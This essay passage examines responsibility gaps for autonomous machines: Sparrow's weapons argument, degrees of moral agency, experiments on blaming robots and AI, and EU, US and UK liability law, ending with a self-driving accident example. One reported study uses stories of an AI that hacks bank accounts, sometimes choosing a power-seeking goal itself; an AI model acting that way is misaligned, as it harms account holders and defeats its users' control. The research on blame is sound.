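Premise 4 is fairly secure for existing machines. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up and destroying it. He says none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved people, so that they would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person in danger. Hellström replies that it may make sense to "punish" a robot that changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame.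 But a spam filter also changes its behaviour when its user corrects it, and nobody thinks the correction is a punishment.

Premise 5 leaves out the state. Leveringhaus points out that the United States compensated Afghan families after one of its sergeants shot civilians, even though he had left his base without permission and acted outside the chain of command. Hellström suggests that a society could share responsibility for its robots, much as it accepts road deaths without blaming whoever set the speed limit. Either arrangement would get the families some money, but in the Afghan case there was also a person who could be tried for the shootings.

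An army could avoid the problem by keeping people involved. Leveringhaus notes that responsibility can cover future duties as well as past actions, so an army could give someone the duty to supervise the weapon and the power to override it. Sparrow agrees that human approval would work for a while, but he expects it to disappear because battles are getting faster and enemies can jam the link to the operator.

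### Why the argument stops short of the landmine

Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap doesn't apply to landmines, even though they have the highest grade for their share of the decisions. On his account, then, that share alone doesn't create a gap. He places the gap in a range of autonomy with blurred ends. Things below the range have little or no autonomy in his sense and can only be causes, so any responsibility belongs to whoever put them there. Full moral agents are above the range and are responsible for their own actions.

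Yet Sparrow also says that anti-personnel mines violate the condition in premise 1, because nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. The two remarks are compatible if they concern different faults. People can blame the soldier who laid the mine, but he never considered this particular victim, whereas they can't blame the bomber, which did consider its victims.

A responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow describes therefore arises only when a machine has a large share in the decision, is complex enough to surprise its makers, and is too unlike a human moral agent to be held responsible itself.

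Sparrow's example of an intermediate case is a child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes his own choices, so his commander doesn't fully control him, but he doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. The example partly weakens Sparrow's argument, because most people blame the commander a great deal, and international law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15. But people blame the commander for arming a child at all, which isn't quite the same as blaming him for each person the child shoots.

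### Responsibility in degrees

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro argues that moral agency is a continuum, using children as an example. Children can't sign contracts or buy alcohol, and adults don't hold them fully responsible, but nobody treats them as mere objects. He expects robots to move along the continuum gradually, first making choices whose moral importance only people recognise, then reasoning with ethical principles that people built in, and later perhaps developing principles of their own.

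The comparison between robots and children is limited because more autonomy doesn't necessarily bring more understanding. People hold a 14-year-old partly responsible because she partly understands what she is doing, and they expect her to understand more at 18. A robot with better sensors and more freedom may understand no more than before. The law also sets thresholds for children, such as a minimum driving age, even though they develop gradually, and somebody would have to choose similar thresholds for robots.

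Asaro warns against treating robots as moral agents too early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. He would start from the law, which can already divide responsibility among the designers, makers and users of a product without a theory of moral agency. The law also holds companies liable, although they aren't human beings.

Hellström predicts that people will assign more moral responsibility to a robot as its autonomous power increases. He finds the same pattern among humans, since a politician with many powers and wide freedom to use them bears more responsibility than a soldier under strict orders. He thinks most people wouldn't hold a cruise missile responsible for anything, but might feel differently if it talked to its commander in flight and suggested new targets. Holding a robot more responsible needn't reduce the blame on people, just as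 a general remains responsible for what his soldiers do under his orders even if they are responsible too.

### Whether people blame machines

People do blame machines, but it is less clear that they blame more autonomous machines more. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students about two computer errors: giving a cancer patient too much radiation and rejecting a qualified job applicant. On average, 21% of the students, or about six people, consistently held the computer morally responsible. It made no significant difference whether the computer worked alone, under someone with little authority, such as a hospital orderly, or under an expert, such as the patient's doctor. With so few students, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

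According to Hellström, Kim and Hinds found in 2006 that people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue at one stage than when it asked a person for confirmation. The experiment compared only two levels of autonomy, so it can't show that blame is proportional to autonomy, though Hellström describes it that way. People also blamed the robot less when it explained its behaviour.

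*Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (University of Washington, 2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted participants' scavenger hunt items and denied them a $20 prize. Afterwards, 65% of participants said Robovie was at least partly to blame. According to North Carolina State University, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found that people usually blamed a robot for an error if they had been told that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it. But *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners, human or machine, that seemed to have less agency.

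*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) is the clearest recent test of levels. About 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and its user were each to blame and how much each had caused the losses.

| Who chose what | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Cause: AI | Cause: user |
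| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low autonomy: the user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| Medium: the user asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| High: the AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Blame for the AI rises by 26 points when it chooses the means, then stays level when it also chooses the goal, in pursuit of power. These figures look more like a single threshold between carrying out someone's plan and making one than like blame in proportion to autonomy. The user orders a crime in the low-autonomy story but not in the medium one, which probably explains much of the drop in his share of the blame. The experiment doesn't fully test Hellström's prediction, because autonomous power includes the range of things a machine can do, which was the same in every story.

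Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. People saw the human as more of a cause than they had seen the AI when it did the hacking. Other studies they cite had mixed results. Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, while Qiao and colleagues (2025) found little difference between humans and AI in healthcare.

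### Whether they should

None of these experiments shows that the machines deserved the blame. Some of the people who blamed them may only have meant that the machine caused the harm. Of the reasons Friedman and Millett's students gave for blaming the computer, 96% referred to its part in the chain of events, whereas 80% of their reasons for blaming people referred to negligence or another failure to meet a reasonable standard. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, propose a different explanation, that people attribute guilty states of mind to AI systems. If they do, their blame is sincere, but it is only as justified as their belief about the machine's mind.

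Hellström accepts that being inclined to hold robots responsible doesn't justify doing so, and he would use the experiments to design robots that people are less tempted to blame. Friedman and Millett similarly want computer systems to make clear that a person is responsible for the consequences.

Misplaced blame can also cost a victim money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to each judge, as jurors, two of four cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. In one case, swindlers had used AI to clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and fake her kidnapping. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company running the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to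 divide it again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror assigns 80% of the fault to the company, 20% to the AI and none to the victim. If the AI's share goes to the company, she can recover everything. If half of it goes to her instead, she gets $90,000 in most American states and nothing in the few that deny compensation to any victim who is at all at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect everything they are owed from any one party that carelessly used or deployed generative AI. This would help when blame has shifted to a user with no money, but not when it has shifted to the victim.

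### Laws that refer to autonomy

In 2017, the European Parliament proposed making liability proportional to a robot's autonomy. A 2016 draft of its resolution on robotics had said that the greater a robot's autonomy or ability to learn, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. The adopted version instead said that the more autonomous the robot and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. The change is an improvement because the draft would have rewarded companies for building machines they couldn't control. The resolution also asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they cause.

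The resolution wasn't binding, and neither idea became law. Over 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and by 2020 Parliament itself saw no need for it. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025 because governments couldn't agree.

The EU has passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they weren't negligent. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and they can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to prove one.

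The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but doesn't list the levels. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. A simple program that scores loan applicants can be high-risk, while a far more autonomous one that plays computer games is not. Once a system is classed as high-risk, human oversight must be in proportion to its risks, level of autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to disregard the system's output and stop it, and the Act mentions the danger that they will trust it too much.

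These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use, such as Sparrow's bomber.

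In American law, responsibility depends mostly on fault rather than on a machine's autonomy. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 Colorado law under which courts decide how much the developer and the deployer were each at fault when an automated decision system discriminates.

### The responsibility index

A recent proposal would supplement Moor's four kinds of ethical agent with a responsibility index that grades a system on complexity, autonomy and predictability. Each grade is meant to trigger a type of duty under the AI Act: risk management for complexity, human oversight for autonomy, and, for low predictability, records and explanations that let people trace what the system did.

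Predictability is a useful addition because Sparrow's argument depends on it. A learning weapon could be as autonomous as a mine but much less predictable. But the index has no tested thresholds yet, so it can't show how unpredictable a system must be before someone has to act. It also fits the AI Act only loosely, since a change in a system's complexity doesn't by itself change its risk class.

| Rule or proposal | What it responds to | Factor it tracks |
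| --- | --- | --- |
| Parliament's 2017 proposal on liability | Instructions, training, learning and autonomy | Share of decisions and complexity |
| Electronic persons | Sophistication and autonomy | Share of decisions and complexity |
| Product Liability Directive | Defects, learning and difficulty of proof | Complexity |
| AI Act's high-risk class | Purpose | None directly |
| AI Act's oversight duty | Risk, autonomy and context | Share of decisions |
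| Colorado's 2026 law | Fault of developers and deployers | None directly |
| Responsibility index | Complexity, autonomy and predictability | Share of decisions and complexity |

None of them reflects how closely the machine's mind resembles a human moral mind. This is sensible as long as people and companies pay for the harm, because a victim's compensation then doesn't depend on whether the machine understood what it did.

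### One accident at three levels

Suppose a woman is pushing her bicycle across a British road at night. A car's software fails to recognise her, so the car hits her without braking and breaks her leg. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, assigns responsibility differently depending on how much of the driving the car does.

| SAE level | The person in the car | Who answers for the driving | Who pays the woman |
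| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A driver who must watch the road | The driver | The driver's insurer, if he was careless |
| 3 | A "user-in-charge" who may look away until the car asks for help | The company that obtained approval for the self-driving system | The car's insurer |
| 4, with nobody at the wheel | A passenger | The same company, while a licensed operator oversees the journey | The car's insurer |

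At level 2, the driver can't excuse himself by saying the software was steering. If he was reading his phone, the police can prosecute him. He may also have a complaint against the manufacturer, but his duty to watch the road doesn't depend on whether that complaint succeeds.

At level 3, he was allowed to look away, so he is immune from prosecution for how the car drove itself. He loses this protection if the car signalled him to take over and he didn't do so in the time allowed. The company answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend its approval. The insurer pays the woman without her having to show anyone was careless, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

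At level 4, the passenger may have been asleep and is not at fault. The company may have tested the car thoroughly and been unable to foresee the error. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, and the woman has suffered the kind of harm that Sparrow worries about, but she still receives compensation.

In the fatal Uber accident in Tempe, the safety driver wasn't paying adequate attention. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, describes responsibility as spread among software engineers, safety operators and state regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board found that an inadequate safety culture at Uber contributed to the death. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company. In 2023, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.
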